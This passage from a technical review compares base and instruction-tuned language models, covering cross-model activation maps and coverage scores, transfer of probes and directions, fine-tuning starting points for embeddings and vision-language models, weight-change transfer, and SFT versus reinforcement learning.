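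A researcher must also decide which layers to pair, which isn't an issue for a base model and its instruct version. Researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth, such as three quarters of the way through each model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network that predicts each target layer's activations from a weighted mix of source layers. Across 42 pairs of instruct models, the weights usually spread over several neighbouring layers, and forcing the network to use only one source layer made its predictions worse.

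Pairing layers with learned weights instead of by relative depth improved the transfer of a probe only modestly. Sudakov and colleagues took one model's probe for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions and applied it to another model's mapped activations. Going from smaller to larger models, the probe scored 0.693 with learned weights and 0.664 with relative depth, where chance is 0.5. Going from larger to smaller models, it scored 0.658 and 0.654. Poor layer pairing can therefore weaken a transfer but is unlikely to explain a complete failure.

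### Maps that fail in a new domain

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found near-complete failures. They paired five "teacher" models with four smaller "students", all instruction-tuned, and fitted a ridge map for each of the 20 pairs. During generation, they mixed the teacher's mapped activation into the student's. This corrected an average of 25% of the student's wrong answers to questions the teacher got right, both on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Those averages use the best of 128 settings for each pair, so they are probably optimistic.

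They then fitted each map on 200 questions from one dataset and tested it on 100 from the other. They measured fit with R², the fraction of variance explained, where a map that always predicts the average activation scores 0. On new questions from their own dataset, the maps averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. The TruthfulQA maps averaged −3.83 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K maps averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Every map failed on the other dataset, across all 20 pairs and in both directions. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, orthogonal parts of each model's activation space.

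An R² of −3.83 means that the squared error is almost five times as large as it would be if the map always predicted the average. An error in the average alone can make R² this low. Suppose the target's activations on maths problems have a variance of 1, and a map predicts every difference between the problems perfectly but is off by a constant vector of squared length 4. Its R² is 1 − 4 = −3, yet it would still map a direction built from a difference correctly, because the constant cancels. Even within one dataset, R² was a poor guide to usefulness, with a correlation of −0.07 with the share of corrected answers.

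A follow-up from the same group, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, offers a simpler explanation. The map fails in a new domain because it is extrapolating beyond its data. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with 11 instruct models from five families, which form 110 ordered pairs, and nine kinds of question. These results are for layers halfway through each model:

| Map fitted on | Tested on | R² |
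|---|---|---|
| One domain, 600 questions | The same domain | 0.48 |
| One domain, 600 questions | The other eight | −1.94 |
| All nine domains, 5,400 questions | All nine | 0.47 |
| All nine domains, 600 questions in total | All nine | 0.27 |
| Eight domains | The ninth | −0.62 |

A single map can work almost as well across all nine domains as nine specialized maps, so the earlier failures don't mean that two models correspond in some domains and not in others. The domains could still occupy separate directions, in which case one large matrix could contain nine unrelated maps. The last two rows suggest that domains share only part of the map. Spreading 600 questions over nine domains gives a worse fit for each domain than using all 600 on that domain, and data from eight domains isn't enough to predict the ninth.

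### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derived a score for how well a map's data cover a particular tool. For a direction δ in the source model,

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀX_c

The matrix S describes what ridge regression does to each direction in the source. Along an axis where the texts' activations have a total squared spread of s, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the direction. This fraction is close to 1 if the activations vary a lot along the axis, and it is zero if they don't vary at all, because the texts then provide no evidence about where the axis should map.

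Suppose that λ is 1 and the source and target represent two features identically. A tool uses both features equally, so δ = (1, 1). The texts used to fit the map have a spread of 9 along the first feature and 0.1 along the second.

- The map keeps 9/10 = 0.90 of the first feature and 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 of the second.
- The carried direction is (0.90, 0.09), which is 39 degrees away from the correct one.
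- The coverage score is √(0.90² + 0.09²)/√2 ≈ 0.64.

If the researcher adds texts that raise the second spread to 9, the carried direction becomes (0.90, 0.90) and c rises to 0.90. The direction is then exactly right after rescaling. The two models are identical in this example, so the 39-degree error came entirely from the choice of texts.

The general result assumes that the two models correspond linearly on the map's texts and on the tool's, apart from random noise. That is, y = xA + b + noise for some matrix A and offset b. The angle θ between the expected carried direction and the expected native one then satisfies

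sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖·‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

The bound follows from comparing the native direction in the target, δA, with the carried one, which is on average δSA. The error is therefore δ(I − S)A. Along each axis, the kept fraction s/(s + λ) and the lost fraction λ/(s + λ) add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. Summing the squares over all axes shows that the lost part, δ(I − S), has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). The matrix A stretches this part by at most a factor of ‖A‖, and dividing by the length of the native direction gives the bound.

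The number κ is at least 1, and it is large when A shrinks the tool's direction much more than others. If κ is large enough, the bound allows every angle. With a coverage of 0.58, for instance, this happens when κ is above about 1.23. The linear assumption seems reasonable where the map has data, since a more flexible nonlinear map raised R² by only about 0.05.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the coverage score to a refusal direction and to two tools that only read a model's activations. Their correctness direction is the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and they use it to pick the answer with the highest projection. They built and tested it separately on ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA. They built their sentiment probe from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. They transferred each tool using several maps. They fitted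 one of these maps on ordinary questions plus unlabelled "task prompts", which are answer options or reviews like those the tool reads. Each table cell gives the average coverage score, then the result.

| Map fitted on | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy, compared with the native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 0.31, −65% | 0.32, 15% | 0.30, −32.0 points |
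| Ordinary questions | 0.58, 16% | 0.64, 77% | 0.63, −7.8 points |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 0.77, 73% | 0.73, 82% | 0.87, −0.9 points |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 0.83, 88% | 0.93, 98% | 0.90, +0.2 points |

The ARC tool transferred poorly even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. The tool's input is a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions without answers. The texts used to fit the map therefore need to match the tool's inputs in form as well as subject.

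The score is most useful for judging the data used to fit a map. Across all pairs, maps and repeats, its rank correlation with success was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. When the data were held fixed, it was much less useful for choosing between source models, except for ARC with task prompts. To compare source models, the researchers put mapped activations into the target model and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Pairs with smaller changes tended to transfer correctness better, with rank correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA.

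Carrying a direction over from another model can save some labelling. With 200 unlabelled questions, a carried ARC direction recovered 88% of the native effect, about as much as a direction built in the target model from 25 labelled questions.

### Base and instruct models as sources

All 11 models in the main experiments were instruction-tuned. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the correctness and sentiment tests with four base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), so base and instruct sources can be compared. The table gives average recovery, excluding pairs of a base model and its own instruct version. "General" means a map fitted on ordinary questions.

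| Tool and map | Base → base | Base → instruct | Instruct → base | Instruct → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, general | −9% | 24% | −63% | 16% |
| TruthfulQA, general | 89% | 72% | 78% | 77% |
| Sentiment, general | 48% | 81% | 66% | about 80% |
| ARC, with task prompts | 61% | 88% | 68% | 88% |
| TruthfulQA, with task prompts | 100% | 97% | 101% | 98% |
| Sentiment, with task prompts | 97% | 93% | 93% | about 100% |

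With the general map, the ARC results suggest narrowing, but the sentiment results do not. On ARC, base sources did 54 points better than instruct sources in base models and 8 points better in instruct models. On TruthfulQA, they did 11 points better in base models and 5 points worse in instruct models. On sentiment, they did 18 points worse in base models and about the same in instruct models. Splitting the results into source and target parts, as in the fair test described earlier, gives base sources an advantage of 31 points on ARC and 3 on TruthfulQA, and a disadvantage of about 9 on sentiment. If instruction tuning always made representations less general, base sources should have done better on all three.

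The negative ARC figures also look worse than they are. Recovery is zero when a direction chooses answers as well as the model's own probabilities do, and those probabilities are a fairly strong baseline on ARC. Random directions carried through the same map averaged −185% recovery for instruct-to-base pairs and −190% for base-to-base pairs. Setting the random result to 0% and the native one to 100% changes the four ARC figures to roughly 62%, 68%, 43% and 66%, in the order of the table. On this scale, base sources still lead instruct sources by about 19 points in base models, but by only 2 in instruct models.

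Adding task prompts removed base sources' advantage. On ARC, instruct sources then did 7 points better than base sources in base models and equally well in instruct models. For the other two tools, the differences were at most about 7 points. This matters for the narrowing hypothesis because unlabelled prompts only improve the map and can't restore a feature that tuning has deleted from the source. So the instruct models still had directions that worked in other families, but the general map had failed to carry them.

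Tuning may still make a tool harder to carry with ordinary data. The coverage score depends on how much the source's activations vary along the tool's direction, and ordinary questions might produce less of that variation in an instruct model than in its base model. Comparing the coverage scores of the four base models with those of their instruct versions would test this.

The pairs left out of the table show how much the map itself can lose. With the general map, directions carried from a base model to its own instruct version recovered only 44% of the native effect on ARC, and those carried from instruct to base recovered 34%. Task prompts raised these figures to 80% and 92%. Copying the direction unchanged might have worked better for such closely related models, because it keeps the parts of the direction that the map's data don't cover.

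There are several reasons not to read much into the source comparison:

- Only two of the four base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, passed the 5-point threshold for native gains on ARC. The base-to-base average therefore comes from six pairs and the instruct-to-base average from 20, all with the same two targets.
- The tests with base models used one random seed. In the main experiments, changing the seed moved a typical pair's ARC recovery by about 22 points with the general map.
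- The native gain in Gemma's base model was 14 points, or 70 of the 500 test questions, so seven questions change its recovery by 10 points.
- The base sources all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, while the instruct sources ranged from 1 to 72 billion. With task prompts, the two smallest instruct sources did much worse than the others on ARC in the main experiments, which could have lowered the instruct average here too.

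The native results, which avoid the problem with the map, favour the instruct models. On ARC, the native direction's accuracy rose from 72% in the base model to 78% in the instruct version for Qwen, and from 77% to 85% for Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the native direction failed the 5-point test before tuning, but afterwards it beat the model's probabilities by 16 and 12 points respectively. However, instruction tuning trains models to pick right answers, so this is another concept that it is unlikely to harm.

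A better comparison would build the same tools in each of the four base models and in its own instruct version, then use maps fitted on the same texts to transfer both sets to the same target models in other families. Each pair of sources would then match in size and architecture. Repeating the comparison over several seeds and including a concept that instruction data rarely need would test the narrowing hypothesis more fairly.

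## Training something new on a base model or on its instruct model

Someone building a product on an open model usually has a new task and must choose a checkpoint to train. If instruction tuning narrows representations, the base model should be the better starting point, especially when the product will handle inputs unlike the training examples. Researchers have compared base and instruct models as starting points for text embeddings, vision and ordinary fine-tuning. Base models often do better, but a loss of features during instruction tuning is rarely the only possible explanation.

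### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison gives both starts the same data, the same budget and the same tuning effort:

1. Choose a task that neither model has trained on.
2. Train both models on the same examples for the same number of steps, with several random seeds.
3. Try the same range of learning rates for each start and use validation data to choose the best one for each. A single fixed rate may suit one start better than the other.
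4. Record scores at several amounts of training data, including none.
5. Test on familiar data and on unfamiliar data, such as another language, subject or format.

The first step, choosing a task that is new to both models, is the hardest because the instruct model may already have been trained on any given task. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models themselves, so they knew which tasks each one had been trained on. They still considered it unfair to compare these models' raw scores with those of base models, which were given only a few examples in the prompt, so they compared how scores varied across tasks.

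Comparing an instruct model with its base model can mislead in either direction if post-training included data similar to the new dataset. Suppose the instruct model goes from 70% to 72% after training on the new dataset, while the base model goes from 40% to 71%. The base model looks like a far better learner if we compare gains, but the instruct model looks slightly better if we compare final scores. Because of the earlier practice, neither comparison reveals much about the representations. The post-trained Olmo 3 that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested had this problem with grade-school maths. Using a model with public post-training data helps, as does inventing the facts that the models must learn.

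Full fine-tuning can also rebuild a missing feature, so equal final scores don't show that the base and instruct models started with equally good representations. Freezing each model and training only a small new part on top of it is a more direct test.

### Text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Many developers now make embedding models from language models. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, did this with matched pairs of starting checkpoints. They removed the output layer, let every token attend to the whole text and averaged the last layer's vectors. They then trained all the weights on 1.6 million examples with the loss

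loss = −log [exp(sim(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, d)/τ)]

Here q is a query, p is the passage that matches it, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.02. The sum runs over p and many passages that don't match. Minimizing the loss pulls q towards p and away from the other passages.

The later checkpoint had gone through SFT in one pair and RLVR in the other four. The table lists the earlier checkpoint's score, then the later one's, each averaged over three seeds.

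| Pair | Multilingual tasks | Code tasks | Search that needs reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, SFT | 53.5 → 41.5 | 55.3 → 56.3 | 13.1 → 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, RLVR | 51.3 → 51.3 | 57.4 → 57.5 | 14.1 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RLVR | 54.7 → 54.5 | 59.0 → 58.7 | 17.7 → 17.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, RLVR | 46.2 → 46.3 | 45.5 → 45.9 | 9.0 → 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 59.9 → 59.8 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 18.1 → 18.2 |

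The 12-point drop in the first row is the largest loss in any of these comparisons. In that row, starting from the instruct model lowered scores only on the broad multilingual tasks and slightly raised them on code and reasoning, which post-training tends to emphasize. This pattern fits narrowing, because a starting point that was simply worse should have lowered scores on every task.

However, the drop comes from a single pair of very small models. Results were similar across the three seeds, so chance in the embedding training doesn't explain it. The learning rate might, because Chan and colleagues used the same one for every model. Training choices can change scores substantially, as when the R1-Distill model's multilingual score fell by about 4 points after they trained it with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Repeating the SFT comparison on larger pairs, with a search over learning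 rates and separate results for each language, would show whether the loss is general.

Identical embedding training didn't erase all the differences between starting points. Chan and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version tuned on reasoning examples, using nearest-neighbour overlap (the number of neighbours in both models' lists divided by the number in either list). With ten neighbours, the overlap was 0.068 both before and after the embedding training, so the two models still differed in fine detail. The main results don't include embedding scores for this pair, so it isn't clear whether the difference affected performance.

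### Vision-language models

Developers commonly build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. The language model then has to learn to use vectors that come from images. Instruct models were the default choice for this when *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) compared Llama 2 with Vicuna v1.5, an instruction-tuned version of it. The two vision-language models had similar benchmark scores, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.35). The model built on Vicuna wrote longer, less specific answers and was more likely to describe things that weren't in the image.

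Both models also trained on 40,000 ordinary chat conversations, so the base model received some instruction tuning too. Leaving these conversations out barely changed benchmark scores, but the vision model built on Llama 2 then produced racist answers to hostile prompts. A base model may be a good starting point for learning a new skill but lack safeguards that an instruct model already has.

A much larger study does find a difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, trained more than 150 vision-language models on 34 language models from seven families. They used one recipe throughout, first training only the projector on about 5 million samples, then the whole model on about 12 million. They fitted the average score P on 35 image benchmarks with

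P = A·S + B·ln D + P₀, where B = B₀ − B_m·S

S is a score for the language model's ability on text, D is the amount of image-and-text training data in billions of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A measures how much text ability carries over at the start, and B measures how much the model gains from more data. The fitted B_m is positive, so models that are better at text gain less from each increase in data.

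Base models had a lower A but a higher B, and their B fell more slowly as S rose. Suppose an instruct model leads its base model by 3 points at 1 billion tokens, but the base model gains 1 more point than it does each time ln D rises by 1. The base model catches up when ln D = 3, at about 20 billion tokens. A researcher who stopped at 5 billion would choose the instruct model. This may partly explain why *Prismatic VLMs*, which used far less data, found no clear difference.

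The instruct models may gain more slowly partly because they have less left to learn. That could explain why base models catch up, but not why they end up ahead, which Li, Wang and colleagues report and attribute to an "alignment tax". Their results are the broadest evidence that base models are better starting points for vision training, but they don't show whether instruction tuning removed useful features or added answering habits that the new training has to undo. Scores from the end of the first stage, when the language model is still frozen, would help to separate these explanations.

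The amount of instruction tuning may not matter much, at least for the final scores. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports that a vision-language model did about as well with a language model trained on much less instruction data as with an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

### Moving a weight change from one model to the other

A developer who wants an assistant with a new skill faces a dilemma, because a base model may learn the skill well but isn't a good assistant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, train the base model and then add its weight change to the instruct model:

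W_I′ = W_I + (W_B′ − W_B)

W_B and W_I are the original weights of the base and instruct models, and W_B′ are the base model's weights after the new training. The sum is possible because both models have the same architecture, and it may work because their weights are similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training changed the weights by only about 3% of their average size.

They trained 13 models on 2,000 varied instruction examples and averaged the results over 19 benchmark scores in maths, code and general knowledge. These are six of the models:

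| Model | Original instruct model | Instruct model trained directly | With the base model's weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The transferred change beat direct training in 11 of the 13 models, although the paper describes the advantage as consistent. Most of the differences were small. The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the advantage, because the transferred change also did better in Llama-3.2-1B when the researchers tried four learning rates for each method.

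In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version on 1,000 medical reasoning examples and tested all four combinations of source and target on five sets of medical questions. The table gives the change in the average score.

| Weight change learned in | Added to the base model | Added to the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.55 | +2.70 |
| Instruct model | −0.30 | −0.85 |

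The change learned by the base model works better in either target. Splitting the 3-point gap between +2.70 and −0.30 as before attributes 2.2 points to the source and 0.8 to the target. Training the base model therefore produced the better change, but the trained base model still scored lower than the directly trained instruct model (30.1 against 31.4). All these scores are low, and the test covers one very small model, so a difference of a point could easily be noise.

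Wu and colleagues argue that the way an instruct model already answers interferes with new learning, and their training records support this. When they trained Qwen3-8B, the instruct model's loss began 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. Training first has to change the instruct model's existing way of answering to match the new examples. The resulting weight change may remove useful behaviour, while the base model's weight change contains less of this correction.

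That explanation doesn't require any lost features, and the success of the transferred change is some evidence that few were lost. The base model's weight change relies on features at particular places in the network. If instruction tuning had deleted those features or moved them to new directions, adding the change to the instruct model should have helped little.

The advantage was also small when the models had a lot to learn. On questions about charts, direct training on 10,000 examples raised the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision instruct model's score from 22.1% to 74.4%, and adding the base model's weight change instead raised it to 74.1%. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 41.9% to 60.3% with direct training and to 63.8% with the transferred change. Both instruct models could still learn a new skill.

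Weight changes also transfer in the other direction, from an instruct model to a different base model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the weight change from Llama 3.0 8B's post-training to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval rose by 46.9%, and the resulting model surpassed the official Llama 3.1 instruct model without further training. Continued pretraining on specialist text can damage a model's instruction following, and *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead* describes a similar method for this case, which adds back the weight difference between the original instruct and base models. Instruction tuning seems to work partly as an addition that developers can move between closely related models, which would be surprising if it thoroughly rewrote the base model's features.

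### Weakening instruction tuning

The same arithmetic can make instruction tuning weaker. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied this method, partial adaptation, which keeps only a fraction λ of the weight change:

W = W_B + λ(W_I − W_B)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and setting λ = 1 gives the instruct model. Across several model families and sizes, lowering λ from 1 made the models better at few-shot learning, which means learning a task from solved examples in the prompt. It also made them worse at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval.

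Few-shot learning is a kind of transfer to a new task, so the result fits the narrowing hypothesis. But few-shot scores measure behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about representations. A strongly tuned model might represent the task just as well but reply too conversationally to match the expected answer. Researchers could test this by fitting native probes at several values of λ, without further training the language model. If few-shot scores rise as λ falls but the probes do equally well at every λ, tuning has changed how the model uses its representations more than what they contain.

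Comparisons of finished models have the same limit. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as solved if any of 20 answers was correct. With no examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 91% of GSM8K problems, and the instruct model scored 33 points lower. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the base model solved 95.4% and the instruct model 91.5%, so the instruct model hadn't lost the ability to do the problems.

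On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, without examples, the base model did better in most pairs, by 6.8 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.1 for Kimi K2. The instruct model did better for Qwen3-8B, by 4.8 points, and for DeepSeek-V3.1, by 2.8.

These scores favour variety, because a question counts as a success if any one of 20 answers is correct. On MedCalc's diagnosis questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 93%, far above the 68% of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 instruct model. The tiny model is unlikely to be better at diagnosis. If a question has ten plausible answers, 20 random guesses include the right one 88% of the time. Munjal and colleagues also started each base-model answer with a different likely first token, which makes the answers more varied, but used ordinary random sampling for the instruct models.

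As with Tülu 3.1, which model scores higher can depend on the number of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with RLVR scored higher than their base models when each had a few attempts, but lower when each had many. The grading method also matters. Munjal and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's base model led by 10.8 points on a harder maths benchmark under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

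Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that their instruction-tuned models tended to do well on the tasks that the base models could do when given examples. They concluded that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do.

### How pretrained representations affect new learning

None of these comparisons isolates the representations as the cause of a difference. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) does, but for models that differ only in the random seed of their pretraining. The same method would work for comparing base and instruct models.

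Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The generalization test mixed cities from the two groups.

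The models' pretraining losses fell within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models, including many that failed on mixed groups, did well on new questions like the training examples, with a median accuracy of 89%. A comparison of training from a base model and from an instruct model could therefore miss a large difference if it tested only on questions like the training examples.

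To test whether the representations caused this, Yang and Park trained poor models to imitate a good model's activations at layer 5, by adding the loss

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the layer-5 activation for text x, θ are the poor model's weights and θ_teacher are the good one's. They first did this on pretraining text, then kept the extra loss during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose to 28% and 27% in two models. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, so the benefit came from the internal representation.

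The method also worked in two real language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Yang and Park taught them facts about invented people, cities and countries, so the models could not have practised with these facts earlier, and then asked questions that required combining two of them. The weakest 160-million-parameter model answered 22% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. Holding its layer-10 activations near their starting values raised this to 26%, and pulling them towards a stronger model's activations raised it to 40%. This extra benefit appeared only in deep layers.

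The same experiment could test the narrowing hypothesis directly. A researcher would fine-tune an instruct model on a new task twice, once pulling its deep activations towards those of its base model and once towards the instruct model's own starting activations. If pulling towards the base model gave better results on unfamiliar data, that would be strong evidence that instruction tuning had made the representations less useful for new learning. Since both models come from the same pretraining run, differences between pretraining seeds wouldn't affect the result.

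There may be no quick substitute for such experiments. Yang and Park found that summaries of a pretrained model's geometry barely predicted how well it would generalize, which is another reason not to choose a starting checkpoint by its effective rank. A simple probe did somewhat better, but the tenth of models it ranked highest included only 7 of the 15 that generalized best.

### Predicting side effects before training

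SAEs may help with a narrower prediction, namely which other subjects a given round of fine-tuning will affect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, start from the idea that reading solved examples in a prompt changes a model's features in much the same way as training on them. Their method has two steps:

1. Run the model on the training problems with and without solved examples in the prompt, and find the 100 SAE features that change most.
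2. Run it on questions from another subject, with and without solved examples from that subject, and measure how much those 100 features change.

The score for a subject is

score = average of Σⱼ (hⱼ with examples − hⱼ without)²

where hⱼ is the activation of feature j, the sum runs over the 100 features and the average is over questions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 features chosen this way were also among the 100 that changed most when the researchers actually fine-tuned the model on 817 maths problems.

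Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B instruct models and measured the change in performance on each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These changes had a correlation above 0.7 with the predicted scores in all three models. This is promising, but with only 14 subjects, a correlation of 0.7 in one model is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The score is also a sum of squared changes, so it can be used to identify subjects that fine-tuning is likely to affect, but not to predict whether performance will rise or fall.

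All three starting points were instruct models. Computing the score for their base models too, with an SAE trained on each model, would show whether the same maths training is likely to affect more subjects when it starts from the base model or from the instruct model. The 100 chosen features would probably differ between the two SAEs, so the fairest comparison would be between the rankings of subjects. Fine-tuning both models would then test the predictions.

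## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Most instruct models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and then reinforcement learning (RL). If one of these stages causes most of the loss of generality, someone who needs general representations could use a checkpoint from before that stage. In most direct comparisons, SFT changes a model's internals more than RL does, and the model loses more of its old abilities. But few of these comparisons train models under equal conditions, and the size of an internal change doesn't reliably predict how much a model forgets.

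### Features gained and lost

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses crosscoders to compare the two methods. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 maths problems, once with SFT and once with RL. The RL runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base model. They scored each feature from 0 (only in the base model) to 1 (only in the tuned model), using the lengths of its two directions.

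Most features were close to 0.5 after either method. But after SFT, many were above 0.8 and a noticeable number were near 0, as if the model had gained many features and lost others. After RL, few were near either end of the range. Results were similar for a Llama-3.1-8B instruct model. The paper shows these distributions but doesn't count the features at each end, so it's hard to say how many were lost in SFT.

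This may not be direct evidence of narrowing, because the researchers trained these crosscoders with the length penalty that can make shared features look new or lost, and they don't report a latent-scaling check. The crosscoders would probably show more gains and losses for SFT even if it only strengthened or weakened shared features more than RL did.

Both runs started from the same weights and used the same problems, but SFT trained on full solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while RL used only a check of the final answer. SFT's learning rate was also 50 times as high, and Rofin and colleagues found that higher rates move representations further at the same training loss. The difference in features could therefore come from the larger model's solutions or the learning rate.

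RL did better on tests outside maths:

| Model | Training | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| | SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| | RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| | SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| | RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Qwen3-4B probably had enough knowledge to score higher than that before tuning, which suggests that these scores partly measure whether a model can handle the question format. Trouble with the format may also explain the large drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score after SFT.

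The researchers also looked for the features behind RL's gains. Across five tests in Qwen3-4B, they found 50 features that were more active after RL on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected its answers to 21% to 38% of such questions. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge but didn't use it. However, they don't report a control with random features. Because the base model had got all these questions wrong, a disturbance that made it switch to another option at random would correct a third of its answers to four-option questions.

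The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed much the same from early in training, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing. The researchers take this as a sign that RL keeps reorganizing features. But if RL makes few features stand out, the top 50 will be nearly tied in specificity with the features ranked just below them, and small errors could change which ones make the top 50.

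### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a fairer comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. They ran dozens of settings, with overlapping ranges of learning rates, and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. With RL, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more, especially after maths training. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

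They also compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. Since the paragraphs had nothing to do with that task, SFT's changes seem to have spread well beyond it. But the starting model was already an instruct model, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT does to a base model.

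Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The model gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. RL samples answers from the model and rewards the right ones. If it removes C and keeps the ratio between A and B, the model ends up giving A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its distance from the starting model is

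KL = 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.22

No other distribution that is always right has a smaller KL. If the answer in an SFT dataset is always B, training pushes the model towards always giving B, which has a KL of ln(1/0.20), or about 1.61. Both models are always right, but by this measure the SFT model has moved about seven times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version by treating RL as two repeated steps:

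1. Keep only the right answers from the current model π_t and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. This gives q_t, the always-right distribution closest to π_t.
2. Move the model towards q_t by choosing the π that minimizes KL(q_t ‖ π).

If the reward is either 0 or 1 and the model belongs to a mathematically convenient family, repeating these steps leads to the model that is always right and has the smallest KL divergence from the starting point, according to the theorem. Neural networks generally don't belong to such a family, so the theorem explains why RL tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

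To test the idea, they trained a small network to label images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, where an answer was correct if it had the same parity as the digit. SFT trained the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while RL rewarded any correct answer. They measured forgetting on the clothing images. The KL divergence between the original and tuned networks' outputs on digits predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 across both methods, compared with 0.71 in the language models.

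The researchers then used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, and it forgot even less than the network trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier ones. So the forgetting depended mainly on which answers SFT taught, and developers could reduce it by choosing answers the model might have given anyway.

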